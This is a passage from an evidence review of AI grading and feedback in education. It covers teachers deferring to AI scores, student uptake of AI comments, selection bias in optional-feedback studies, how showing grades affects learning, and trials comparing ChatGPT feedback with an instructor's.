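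The marking workload is heavy enough to make skimming tempting. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that reading 50 essays of 1,500 words and writing 200 words on each comes to 85,000 words, nearly the length of Orwell's *1984*.

Jisc recommends dual marking, in which the marker reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback, then gives those notes to the AI for a second draft of the feedback. The marker concentrates on the overall quality of the work, while the AI goes through the criteria and writes up the details. Jisc says this keeps the human in charge and saves time, but gives no figures. Tom Moule, who runs the work at Jisc, was more cautious in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026). He suggested the gain may be richer and faster feedback for the same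 effort, which is close to what happened at Princeton and Michigan.

Graide avoids part of the problem because it does not use a language model. It suggests comments that the same marker wrote on similar earlier answers, so the marker only has to check that an old comment fits.

Jisc's evidence comes from what participants said in meetings, forms and interviews, so it can show that a problem exists but not measure it. The University of Portsmouth's *Can Copilot be your Wingman for Marking and Feedback?* describes a part of the pilot in which an assistant commented on work staff had already marked, and the university shared none of the assistant's output with students.

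A Greek experiment does measure steering, though with scores instead of comments. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a piece of student work with an incorrect score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four of five answers correct, which deserved 8, and the others saw work with only one correct, which deserved 2. The researchers also randomly told teachers that the score came from a colleague or from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

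When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points from the correct mark on average, compared with 1.39 points for those who thought it came from a colleague. When the score was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues report that, for harsh scores, the AI label increased the distance from the correct mark by 22%. They base this on a regression estimate of 0.30 points, but the raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. Statistical adjustment usually changes little in a randomised experiment, so the size of the effect is less certain than the published figure suggests.

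The more worrying result may be how far off the teachers were with either label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off, and on average nearly half of that error remained even when the 5 was labelled as a colleague's. This happened even though the materials marked every answer as correct or incorrect, so the teachers only had to count.

The teachers deferred to the AI even though they rated it as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most did not want to use it, according to *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026). Younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Dolan that real marking is more complex than this single task and involves repeated use of the same tool. Markers without a checklist and under time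 pressure might rely on the AI more, or they might trust their own judgement more.

The experiment did not include comments, but a marker who accepts a harsh score will probably also accept the comment that justifies it. In the Munich mock exam, GPT-4 marked some correct answers wrong. The Greek results suggest that markers would be less likely to correct that kind of error if they knew an AI had made it.

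Asking markers to judge the work before they see the AI's judgement, as at Princeton and in dual marking, seems a sensible protection. The evidence for it is indirect, because none of these studies compared markers who saw the AI's judgement first with markers who saw it last. The order would be easy to randomise.

### Getting students to respond

In the analysis of 14,236 school students' work mentioned earlier, about half changed nothing after AI feedback. Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, looked at whether the way a system presents its comments affects what students do with them.

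The study uses data from RiPPLE, a platform where university students write practice questions, worked examples and notes for one another. Other students rate each piece, and the best become study material. The data cover 13,037 students and 51,296 pieces of work in 70 course offerings. The platform changed how it offered AI help from one semester to the next.

In the first semester, students could request a list of strengths and suggestions, which they could read but not discuss. In the second, an icon that opened a chat with the AI replaced the list. In the third, students received a list again, and the platform prompted them to select suggestions to work on, then opened a chat about those. Students moved on without selecting any suggestions 37% of the time.

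| | List of comments | Optional chat | Select, then chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semester | First, 2025 | Second, 2025 | First, 2026 |
| Model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini |
| Estimated share of work edited after AI help | 14.1% | 0.1% | 26.2% |
| Average number of edits | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Average rating by other students (out of 5) | 4.13 | 4.18 | 4.22 |

The clearest result is that students rarely used the optional chat. Of 15,548 pieces of work, students edited only 32 after asking the AI for help. To use the chat, a student has to realise that she needs help, decide to ask and think of a question. The student in the tax example thought her answer was right, so she would have had no reason to ask about it.

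The advantage of selecting suggestions is less certain. Alsaiari and colleagues acknowledge that they compared different students in different semesters and that the model changed along with the workflow. With the plain list, they also counted an edit as uptake only if the student made it immediately after reading the comments, whereas in the third semester they counted any later edit. This must account for some of the gap between 14.1% and 26.2%, and the number of edits may have a similar problem.

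Ratings can differ between semesters for reasons other than the AI. Work from the second semester, when almost nobody used the AI, scored 0.05 points higher than work from the first, when students could get a full list of comments. The AI cannot explain that difference, which is more than half as large as the 0.09-point difference between the first semester and the third. The researchers also have ratings for 96% of the work in the first two semesters but only 77% in the third, and the missing work may have been better or worse than average.

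A prompt to choose a suggestion may still get more students to act than a list they can scroll past. But even with the prompt, students left about three-quarters of the work unchanged, and in every semester the typical piece received no edits. Editing a practice question also shows only that the student responded. Alsaiari and colleagues did not measure what students could do later without the AI, and the logs do not show whether an edit followed any particular suggestion.

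### The problem with comparing users and non-users

When students decide for themselves whether to use feedback, comparing those who did with those who did not can make useless feedback look effective.

Suppose 100 students can click to see an AI grader's comments, and the comments teach them nothing. The 40 keenest students click and average 80 on the exam, while the other 60 average 70. The students who clicked would have been 10 marks ahead even without the comments. Researchers call this selection bias.

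One solution is to randomise the offer. Half the students can click and half cannot, and the researcher compares everyone who had the offer with everyone who did not, including those who ignored it. With useless comments, both halves average 74. If the comments were worth 5 marks to each student who read them, the half with the offer would average 76. The difference is only 2 marks because 60% of that half never looked, but the researcher can correct for this:

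effect on users = effect of the offer / share of students who used it

Here that gives 2 / 0.4 = 5. The calculation assumes that an ignored offer has no effect and that students without the offer could not get the comments some other way.

Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, report a study in which two comparisons gave different results. In the study, 885 college students training as tutors completed short online lessons on skills such as praising a pupil or responding to a mistake. In some lessons but not others, trainees could ask GPT-3.5-turbo for feedback on a written answer. The feedback included an improved version of the answer. All trainees got standard corrections later in the lesson, then took a short test on a similar situation without feedback.

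Trainees who used the AI feedback scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on the test than those who did not. But being offered the feedback made no significant difference, and the estimate was slightly negative after adjusting for how likely each trainee was to ask for feedback (−0.08, with a margin of error from −0.17 to 0.01). In the published table, trainees used the feedback in 568 of the 1,671 lessons where they could have, about a third, but in the text, a third is the share of lessons without it.

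The same data contain direct evidence of selection. Thomas and colleagues built a model to predict who would ask for feedback, using behaviour such as how long trainees spent on the lessons and how much they wrote. Among trainees who were never offered AI feedback, those the model rated as likely to ask still scored higher. Part of the 0.10 therefore reflects which trainees chose to use the feedback.

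After adjustment, two of the seven lessons showed a significant benefit, with effects of 0.33 and 0.28. If the feedback did nothing, chance would produce two or more significant results in seven tests only about one time in twenty. So the feedback may help in some lessons, provided the model accurately predicts who would have asked.

The randomised comparison also has problems because, for some lessons, every trainee had the offer for a period, so trainees with and without it may have differed in other ways. This probably happened in the lesson on reacting to errors, where trainees without the offer averaged 73% on the test, those who used it 64%, and those who ignored it 56%. Most trainees never saw the feedback, so it is very unlikely to have caused this gap.

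About 16% of feedback requests failed for technical reasons, which could provide a small natural experiment. Trainees whose requests failed wanted the feedback as much as those whose requests succeeded, so comparing the two groups would avoid most of the selection problem.

The feedback may help people who choose it, as the paper's title claims, but the average student will probably not gain much in a course that makes AI feedback optional. The students who ask for it are often those who were already doing better. The test also came minutes after the feedback, and GPT-4o scored the written answers. Trainees who had received feedback wrote longer answers, and Thomas and colleagues could not rule out that some had reused the AI's wording.

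### Three models in one web development course

Selection can also make feedback look harmful, as it did in the live web development course at Aalto University. The course gave students AI hints in addition to the usual test results and error messages. It used o3-mini from September to December 2025, GPT-5-mini from January to May 2026, and GPT-5.5 for about a month after that. Students could get either a hint about one problem in their code or a broader diagnosis with less advice on the solution. Mihaylova and colleagues compared what happened after submissions with and without a hint.

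The immediate results were mostly better with hints. In the first period, the odds that a student's next submission was correct were about 29% higher after a hint about one problem and about 52% higher after a diagnosis. In the first two periods, students who solved an exercise within half an hour needed fewer attempts if they had a hint. The share of students who eventually solved each exercise did not clearly differ, partly because most solved them anyway. The results for GPT-5.5 are much less certain because only 227 first attempts in that period came with a hint.

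Longer hints were followed by worse results. For every extra 205 characters, or about 35 words, the odds that the next submission was correct fell by about half. Students also needed about a fifth more attempts and took about a quarter longer to resubmit. The reason may only be that worse code needs a longer explanation. Mihaylova and colleagues therefore treat a length limit as something to test and do not claim that shortening a given hint would help.

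The most discouraging figure comes from the final project, where students solved 95.6% of steps if they had received a hint on an ordinary exercise earlier in the same part of the course, and 98.1% if they had not. The analysis covers only project steps done without a hint, during the period with GPT-5-mini, by students who had kept up with most of the course. The difference is based on 62 unsolved steps, 33 in the first group and 29 in the much larger second group.

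Mihaylova and colleagues do not conclude that the hints caused this, mainly because of who received them. In that period, students received a hint only if they had opted in and then submitted something wrong, so receiving hints earlier partly reflects having struggled earlier.

The researchers found that students who received hints had already needed a median of 1.5 attempts on project steps begun before their first hint, compared with 1.0 for students who never received any. The students who received hints did not clearly get better or worse on steps begun after their first hint. Both findings fit the idea that these students were weaker to begin with.

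Even so, the researchers do not conclude that selection explains the gap. The analysis of earlier steps covered attempts and time on steps that students solved, while the 95.6% and 98.1% measure whether students solved the steps. Students may also have kept working on some of the "earlier" steps after their first hint. These data can't rule out that the hints did harm, for instance by letting students get through exercises without understanding them.

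During the first period, the system randomly withheld the AI hint on an exercise from some eligible students, which could have allowed a cleaner comparison. But the comparison group in the analysis also includes submissions from times when the hints were switched off, so it is not purely random.

### Who students think wrote the comments

Whether students act on a comment may also depend on where they think it came from. Nazaretsky, Mejia‐Domenzain and Swamy (2025), in *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, asked 472 students to evaluate feedback before and after learning whether a person or an AI had provided it. Once students knew, they rated the AI feedback lower and preferred the human feedback more strongly. They also regarded AI as a less credible source. The pattern was the same across levels of study, genders and subjects. *Can students judge like experts?*, which Nazaretsky also led, had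 the same number of students, so the two papers may describe the same people and should not count as independent evidence.

Lower ratings need not mean that students learn less, and in Jacobsen and colleagues' experiment ratings were not linked to how people used the comments. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) studied behaviour directly. They recruited 150 adults through Prolific to learn to make pictures and animations with code, and analysed the 148 who submitted code. At four points in the tutorial, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave each participant feedback on their own program.

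The researchers randomly told participants that their feedback came from either an AI or a human teaching assistant. One group that knew it came from an AI received it after five seconds, and another after a minute. The group that thought a human had written it also waited a minute. A real assistant would take time to reply, so the researchers needed a delayed AI group to separate the effect of the label from the effect of waiting.

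Among participants who waited a minute for feedback, those who believed that a person was commenting spent 28% more time on the task than those who knew it was an AI (*d* = 0.61), but this result did not meet the stricter threshold set in advance to allow for testing several outcomes. The effect of the delay did meet that threshold. Participants who knew the feedback came from an AI wrote more complex programs if they had to wait a minute for it (*d* = 0.55), perhaps because they used the time to think. Like the evidence on delayed feedback in Shute's review, this is a small reason to doubt that the speed of AI graders is always an advantage.

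In the third group, 23 of 50 people did not believe that a person had written their feedback. These 23 wrote shorter and simpler programs than participants who had waited just as long but were told the feedback came from an AI, and they more often skimmed the feedback. Morris and Maes suggest that an unconvincing claim of human attention may put learners off more than an honest AI label does.

This is another selection problem, because the researchers randomly assigned the label but could not assign belief in it. The believers and doubters were similar in age, coding experience and attitudes to AI, but with only 27 believers and 23 doubters, the comparison could easily miss a difference. Participants also said whether they believed the label only after they had finished, so some may have lost interest first and become suspicious later.

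A comparison that keeps the randomisation must include everyone told that a person wrote the feedback, whether or not they believed it. Morris and Maes note that this group's average is close to or below that of the AI groups. Telling learners that a person wrote the feedback therefore seems to have had no overall benefit, at least among paid online participants who were quick to suspect AI. Students who know their instructor might be more trusting. The study also had no later test without feedback, so it cannot show whether the believers learned more from their extra time on the task.

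Labelling AI feedback honestly does not have to put students off. Jisc's *Formative First* (2026) reports that several institutions found students more accepting of AI when staff described it as a learning companion instead of an automated assessor. At Princeton, the nine students interviewed generally could not tell which comments had started as AI drafts, but all of them wanted a person to stay involved. A label such as "drafted by AI and checked by your instructor" would be accurate for AI-mediated feedback, and Morris and Maes propose testing one like it. It would also give students a reason to expect that the instructor had checked the feedback.

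## What a grade adds to or takes from the comments

An AI grader usually returns a grade along with its comments, so students react to both at once. In the Michigan trial, every student saw a provisional score with the comments on the first draft. If a grade distracts or discourages students, they may learn little even from good comments, and if it motivates them, its effect may be mistaken for that of the comments. Most of the evidence on how grades change the effect of comments comes from older experiments with human markers.

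### Comments, grades or nothing

Butler and Nisan (1986), in *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation*, gave 261 sixth-grade pupils two puzzles in each of three sessions over two days. In one, pupils built words from the letters of a longer word, and in the other, they thought of as many uses for something as they could. After each of the first two sessions, three classes got a one-sentence comment on each puzzle, three got grades and three got nothing. A typical comment was "You thought of many ideas, but not many unusual ones." Before the third session, the experimenters told everyone that that session's work would not be evaluated.

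On the uses puzzle, all three groups started at about 25 points. In the third session, pupils given comments averaged 32.6, those given grades 17.1, and those given neither 15.1. On the word puzzle, pupils given grades did about as well as those given comments (52.6 and 55.5), and both groups did far better than pupils given no feedback (29.5). Grades seem to have sustained pupils' performance on the word puzzle, which asked them to produce words, but not on the uses puzzle, which asked for ideas. The researchers randomised only nine classes, so the results are less certain than one would expect from the number of pupils.

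Later research has found broadly the same. *A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies from primary and secondary schools. Pupils who received grades achieved more than pupils who received no feedback, but were less motivated. Compared with pupils who received comments, they had lower achievement and motivation.

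These studies compare grades with comments, but an AI grader gives both. Butler and Nisan had no group that received both, so their experiment can't show whether adding a grade makes a comment less effective.

### When pupils get both

Butler (1988) added that group in a second experiment with Israeli fifth and sixth graders, reported in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*. Butler randomly gave 12 classes comments, grades or both, and analysed the results of 132 pupils from the top and bottom quarters of their classes. The table shows average scores on similar puzzles before any feedback and in a final session, when pupils expected no further evaluation.

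| | Comments | Grade | Grade and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzle, before | 14.5 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Word puzzle, final session | 18.9 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| Uses puzzle, before | 14.8 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Uses puzzle, final session | 19.6 | 11.7 | 12.1 |

Adding a grade removed the benefit of the comments, and on the word puzzle, pupils who received both did worse than pupils who received only a grade.

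Butler also found that nearly all the pupils who got only a comment could recall at least part of it, compared with 45% of those who also got a grade. Among pupils told to think of more unusual ideas, 77% of those who got only a comment had more original ideas in the final session, compared with 20% of those who also got a grade. The graded pupils who improved seemed to do so regardless of what their comment had advised.

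Butler's results are the best evidence that a grade draws attention away from comments, but the experimenters told pupils that the grade showed how they had done relative to their classmates. Thomas Guskey, a specialist in grading, argues in Education Week (2019) that what feedback conveys matters more than its form. He suggests that grades based on learning goals, or comments such as "You need to work harder", might have had different effects. An AI grader normally marks against a rubric, so Butler's results may overstate the harm its grades do. Koenka and colleagues could not test whether the difference between these two kinds of grade matters.

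In Kappan, a magazine for educators, Guskey also discusses a more favourable experiment by Page (1958). Teachers gave some students only a score and a grade, others a grade with a standard comment, and others a grade with an individual comment. Students with standard comments did better than those without any, and students with individual comments did best. However, every student got a grade, so the experiment doesn't show what a grade adds to or takes from comments.

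### A grade from a teacher or a computer

The experiment closest to AI grading is nearly 20 years old. In *Response to Assessment Feedback* (2008), also published as a journal article in 2009, Lipnevich and Smith studied 464 introductory psychology students at two American universities. The students wrote a 500-word essay on theories of motivation for a course exam and revised it a week later. A third got no comments. The others got detailed comments, which some believed came from their instructor and others from a computer. The researchers also randomly varied whether students saw a grade for the first draft and whether the feedback opened with praise.

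All the comments came from the same two sources. ETS's essay-scoring program e-rater commented on the writing, and the researchers adapted standard comments on the psychology. The table shows scores out of 100 on the revised essay, adjusted for the first draft.

| Comments | Grade hidden | Grade shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 75.37 | +0.72 |
| Apparently from a computer | 80.93 | 80.43 | −0.50 |
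| Apparently from the instructor | 82.74 | 79.63 | −3.11 |

The comments helped whether or not students saw a grade. Students who thought their instructor had written the comments scored about 3 points lower if they also saw a grade. That difference is 0.6 standard deviations using the adjusted figures, or about 0.4 using the ordinary standard deviation of first-draft scores. Students who thought the feedback came from a computer did about equally well with and without the grade.

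The evidence that the instructor's grade lowered scores is stronger than the evidence that it did more harm than the computer's. Based on the published figures, the grade lowered scores by 2.6 points more when it seemed to come from the instructor rather than a computer, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. The scores are also for revised work, not for later work done without help.

### Four history tasks in Madrid

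Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias (2025), in *Impact of Displaying Grades Vs. Not Displaying Grades on Academic Performance*, studied the effect of showing grades over several pieces of finished work. Their 99 students, aged 13 to 17, were in four history classes at a Madrid school, taught by two teachers with two classes each. Over about two months, the students did four tasks, marked out of 10, and always got written comments, mostly short corrections. One of each teacher's classes, chosen at random, saw grades on only the first two tasks, and the other saw them on only the last two. All the students knew that the teachers were grading every task.

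| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades shown first | 5.89 (shown) | 5.81 (shown) | 6.80 (hidden) | 6.73 (hidden) |
| Grades hidden first | 6.37 (hidden) | 5.83 (hidden) | 5.40 (shown) | 6.86 (shown) |

When the arrangement switched at task 3, the classes that now saw grades fell behind by 1.4 points, about 0.9 standard deviations. The gap had closed by task 4. Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias conclude that showing grades hurts at first and that students then adapt. They also mention a significant difference at task 1 in their discussion, but report one only at task 3 in their results.

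Emotions followed a similar pattern. After task 3, the students who had just seen a grade reported fewer positive feelings and more negative ones than the other students, but the difference had disappeared by task 4. Those students had also done worse on task 3, so some of their disappointment may have been about the work itself.

The timing makes the dip hard to interpret. Students did each task before seeing their grade for it, but teachers had told them in advance whether they would see one. The classes that did badly on task 3 expected a grade after two rounds of comments without grades, and had not seen a history grade since a baseline task before the experiment. Expecting a grade may have made them anxious, as Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias suggest. But the classes that did well on task 3 had just received two rounds of comments with grades, which may have helped them. The experiment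 can't separate these two explanations.

With only two classes in each sequence, a difficult topic or a bad week in one class could also have produced much of the gap. The result is more credible because the groups scored almost equally on the baseline task. Panadero also marked the work without knowing the students, and his marks were close to the teachers'.

### Drafts and finished work

*Should You Show the Grade?*, a note for teachers by Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias (2026), distinguishes between feedback on a draft, where a grade tends to do harm, and feedback on finished work, where they found only a temporary dip. Their evidence on drafts is two experiments, one by Butler and Nisan and one by Lipnevich and Smith. Only Lipnevich and Smith's fits, because Butler and Nisan's pupils did new puzzles and never got a grade and a comment together.

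There are good reasons to expect a grade to do more harm on a draft than on finished work, though. A student who is about to revise a draft can use every comment straight away, so anything that distracts her from them lowers her mark. Once the work is finished, she has no immediate use for many of the comments, and a grade can't distract her much from those. "You haven't contextualized it", one of the comments from Madrid, may help with the next history task, but a correction to a date probably won't.

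A grade on a draft can also lead a student to decide it is good enough and stop revising, whereas a new task requires her to start again whatever grade she got last time.

Butler's second experiment doesn't fit this division neatly, because the grade did harm even though the pupils moved on to new puzzles. But the new puzzles closely resembled the old ones, so pupils could apply a comment such as "think of more unusual uses" directly. The harm may depend on whether the student can use the comment in her next task. If so, a grade might do more harm in a course with weekly problem sets of the same type than in one where each essay is on a different subject.

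### How a grade could act by itself

If the economics student who thought sellers would bear the cigarette tax gets "2 out of 6" above her comments, the number could affect what she does next in several ways.

A student might look at the grade and skim the comments, as Butler's pupils seem to have done. Some teachers try to prevent this by holding the grade back. A teacher on the blog of Learning and the Brain, which organises conferences for educators, made students summarise the feedback before seeing their grades. Some paid more attention, but others handed in the summary and kept making the same mistakes. The blog also mentions a 2021 study in which students who got feedback before their grades improved more than those who got the grades first.

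A grade can also change how much a student wants to improve, though not always for the worse. In Lipnevich and Smith's experiment, students who saw a grade reported less confidence and more negative feelings, including those who thought it came from a computer. Praise seemed to reduce the harm, since students with a grade did better if the feedback opened with a compliment. Koenka (2015), in *Grade Expectations*, randomly assigned 13 classes at a girls' secondary school to receive grades, comments, both or neither. Girls who got both lost confidence when the feedback arrived, but their interest in the subject and their wish to master it increased.

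The student may also use the grade to judge how much work is left. For a student with no comments, a low grade may be the only sign that the draft needs a lot of work. Among the weakest students in Lipnevich and Smith's experiment, those with no comments scored 67.9 after seeing a grade and 64.2 without one, though there were fewer than 20 in each group. Students with good first drafts did worse if they saw the grade, whoever they thought had given it, perhaps because some saw a high mark and stopped early.

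Finally, the grade may change how she reads the comments. "Check that against the question" looks like a request for a small improvement next to a 5 and a warning next to a 2. She might also resent a low grade and dismiss the comments as unfair. Lipnevich and Smith found no sign of this on average. Their students rated the feedback about equally accurate and helpful with and without a grade. But those grades were carefully made, and the two people who marked the content agreed almost perfectly. An unfair grade might have a different effect.

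### When the grade comes from an AI

If students in 2008 disregarded a computer's grade, students now might also disregard an AI's grade, and the grade would then be less likely to undermine the comments. The 2008 result may not transfer to AI grading, though. Those students knew that the assignment counted towards their course, but few of them can have had much experience of software that wrote fluent comments. An AI grade may also matter much more to students when it goes on their record than when it is for a practice exercise. None of the AI trials described so far showed the AI's grade to some students and hid it from others while keeping the AI's comments the same.

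An AI's grade may also be wrong in systematic ways. The most detailed evidence comes from OpRaise, a study led by University of Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi and described by 张 (2026) in *学术评判中，“AI考官”能被委以重任吗*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities. The models chose the same degree class as the human markers only about half the time. Accuracy ranged from 35% to 65%, even though the researchers tried giving the models full marking criteria and the expected spread of marks.

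The AI marks bunched in the middle. The models took a few points off essays that people had given 75, a first-class mark, and added a few to essays that people had given 50. They also gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. When the researchers submitted the same essay again later, the mark hardly changed. Consistent marks can therefore still be inaccurate, and averaging several from the same model won't remove this error.

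Some of the bunching would appear with any second marker. Human marks contain errors, so the essays with the highest marks include some that were marked too high, and a second person would on average mark them lower. A fair test would compare the AI with a second human marker, but 张 gives no figure for how often two human markers agreed.

Two other reports are consistent with these findings but add little detail. According to 新浪网's *卡迪夫大学新研究：AI尚无法像人类教师一样可靠地批改作业* (2026), researchers at Cardiff and Melbourne had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays and concluded that AI can't yet mark as reliably as teachers. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that AI tools typically give higher average marks than humans. It appeared two days later and may describe the same research.

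A single error can make an AI grader's marks too high on average and bunch them in the middle. Suppose the grader moves every mark halfway towards 62. An essay worth 75 gets 68.5 and loses its first, while an essay worth 50 gets 56. A class that should average 58 averages 60. The strongest students get too little credit, and the weakest get false reassurance.

### A sound comment next to a wrong grade

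The economics student's answer deserves 2 out of 6. Suppose the AI grader gives her the earlier hint, which credits her for seeing that sellers can raise the price and tells her to check whether they would really lose many customers.

If the grade is 2, she has good reason to suspect that her conclusion is wrong. If the grader pulls her mark towards the middle and gives her 4, she may think her answer is right and just needs a better explanation. The grade may then lead her to misread an accurate comment, so that she adds a sentence about how few customers the sellers would lose and leaves in the mistaken claim that sellers bear most of the tax.

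The opposite can happen to a classmate who correctly writes that smokers bear most of the tax. His answer deserves 6, but the grader gives it 4 and adds, "You could say more about how sellers respond to price." The suggestion is reasonable for a short answer, but he may take the two missing marks to mean that his main point is wrong and change his conclusion.

An inaccurate grade is especially likely to undermine comments that withhold the answer. A comment that gives the answer, such as "Smokers bear most of this tax, because they cut back very little", means the same thing next to a 2 or a 4. A hint leaves the student to work out how serious the problem is, and the grade is her main clue. Many rubrics for judging feedback reward withholding the answer, so the comments that experts rate most highly may also depend most on an accurate grade. Showing the marks for each criterion would help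 only if those marks were also accurate. The student could then see, for example, that she got 0 out of 2 for applying the idea to cigarettes.

### Writing the grade and the comments together

A grader can avoid some of these problems by making the grade and the comments agree, and how the software requests them affects whether they agree. Chen and colleagues report that in Stahl and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, comments written without a score received an average rating of 5.89 out of 7. Comments written together with a score got lower ratings, though still above the midpoint of the scale.

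The order of the score and comments may matter as well as the number of requests, because each piece of text a language model writes depends on the text before it. A model that gives the score first may then write comments that justify it, even if the score is wrong. If the model writes the comments first, it can base the score on the errors it has just described. FeedbackWriter, the Michigan system, also gives reasons before a verdict, but its comments depend on the verdict, so a wrong verdict still produces a wrong comment.

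Requesting the grade and the comments separately prevents a bad score from making the comments worse, but it can also put a comment that points out a basic misunderstanding next to a grade of 5 out of 6. Stahl and colleagues' raters judged the quality of the comments, not whether the comments matched the score. If a model wrote the comments first and then received them in a second request for the grade, the grade could not influence the comments, and contradictions would be less likely. The grade could still be wrong, because a model that misses an error when writing the comments will probably miss it again when grading.

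## Trial designs that separate the comments from the grade

A trial that compares classes with an AI grader to classes without one, as the Letrus trial did, can show whether the whole product helped but not which part of it did.

Suppose researchers compare two AI graders by students' scores on a later exam taken without help. In this invented example, the exam is out of 100 and scores have a standard deviation of 10.

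| What students saw on their earlier work | Average with Grader A | Average with Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither grade nor comments | 60 | 60 |
| Grade only | 61 | 62 |
| Comments only | 63 | 60 |
| Grade and comments | 62 | 62 |

Both graders raise the average from 60 to 62, so a trial comparing either one with no grader would find an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The graders differ only in the two middle rows. Grader A's comments help, but its grade undoes part of the benefit, so the school should hide the grade. Grader B's comments have no effect, so students could skip them.

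### The Royal Holloway trial

A trial can isolate the effect of comments by having the same person grade every student and varying only who writes the comments. *Man vs Machine* (Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov, 2024) describes such a trial with economics undergraduates at Royal Holloway, University of London, in 2023–24. Of the 178 students on two courses, 110 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive comments from a human instructor, ChatGPT 3.5 or ChatGPT 4 for the whole course.

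They chose these courses because each assignment built on the one before. The 46 second-year students wrote a research proposal and then the finished project. The 64 third-year students wrote a literature review, an empirical analysis and a policy brief, all part of one large project.

A member of staff first graded and commented on every script without knowing who was in which group or who had agreed to take part. The researchers then pasted the anonymous scripts from the AI groups into ChatGPT along with the marking criteria, and replaced the human comments with the model's but kept the human grade. A person checked all the AI comments before students saw them and rejected none. Nobody told the students where their comments came from.

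The outcome was the grade on the next assignment, which staff again awarded without knowing which group each student was in. Students who handed in nothing got zero. The table shows how far the AI groups scored above or below the group with human comments, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All 174 later assignments | −0.20 (−0.60 to 0.20) | 0.01 (−0.37 to 0.39) |
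| The 145 where the student had opened the previous feedback | −0.26 (−0.53 to 0.02) | −0.08 (−0.31 to 0.14) |

Across all assignments, the effect of ChatGPT 4's comments relative to the instructor's was 0.008 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.195. Chevalier and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT 4 helps learning "as well as a human", but the estimate is too imprecise to show that, because its comments could have been 0.37 standard deviations worse than the instructor's or 0.39 better. Reviews put the average benefit of feedback at 0.4 to 0.5, so at the lower end ChatGPT 4 would have lost most of that benefit. With about 37 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.55. Showing that two sources of feedback are within 0.2 of each other would take more than 400 students in each group.

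For ChatGPT 3.5, the effect was −0.20 with a standard error of 0.205. The model was probably worse than the instructor, but the data don't rule out a modest advantage. It couldn't read images at the time, so when students pasted in their regression tables as pictures, it could comment only on what the students had written about the tables.

Every student got comments from someone, so the trial also can't show whether any of the comments helped. The next assignment was not an unaided test, because the second-year project was a finished version of the proposal and students doing coursework could ask ChatGPT for more comments.

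For the second-year proposals, the researchers told ChatGPT to end its comments with a fixed paragraph by the instructor, which covered the required data, the choice of regressions and the formatting of tables, and invited students to office hours. The AI groups on that course therefore got some human advice too, which probably made the groups more alike.

### Students who opened the feedback

Chevalier and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 17% of later assignments for which the student had not opened the previous feedback, since its source could not have made a difference. The penalty for ChatGPT 3.5 grew to 0.26 and became significant at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. Their headline finding that ChatGPT 3.5 lowered grades is based on this result.

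Dropping students after randomisation can bring back the selection problem that affects comparisons of users and non-users. Chevalier and colleagues argue that students couldn't tell who had written the feedback before opening it. That is convincing for the first assignment, but by the second the third-year students had already read one set of comments. Students in the AI groups were 11 to 12 percentage points less likely to open later feedback, with a margin of error of about 17 points. This gap could be chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to support the researchers' conclusion that access to feedback explains none of the difference in grades.

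The restriction also removed most of the zeros. By the paper's counts, students failed to submit ten of the 174 assignments, and nine of those ten were among the 29 the researchers dropped. This probably explains why the intervals narrowed even though the sample shrank.

One can correct for unopened feedback without excluding any students by dividing the effect for all students by the share who opened it, as is done when an offer is randomised. This gives −0.20 / 0.83 = −0.24 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 0.01 for ChatGPT 4, with margins of error of nearly half a standard deviation.

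Among students who submitted the work, those with a grade one standard deviation higher were 23 percentage points more likely to open their comments. Keen students may both earn better grades and read more comments, or a low grade may put students off reading the comments. The trial can't separate these explanations because every student got a grade.

### Ethnicity

Chevalier and colleagues also found that the effect of AI comments differed by ethnicity. Among students who had opened their feedback, White students did slightly better with AI comments than with human ones (by 0.12 with ChatGPT 3.5 and 0.26 with ChatGPT 4), and non-White students did worse (by 0.49 and 0.28). The paper reports a penalty of 0.5 to 0.6 for non-White students, but that is the gap between the effects on the two groups. Non-White students' loss compared with human comments is smaller, especially with ChatGPT 4.

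The gap was significant at the 5% level for both models among students who had opened their feedback, but only at the 10% level among all students. The researchers ran 16 tests, covering four characteristics with two models in two samples, and only about 41 participants were White, or about 14 in each group. The scripts carried no names, so the models could not have reacted to a label, as models did in Tan and colleagues' audit. If the gap is real, it must come from differences in the students' writing or in how they used the comments. A trial large enough to settle whether it is real would be worth running.

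### The AI's own grades

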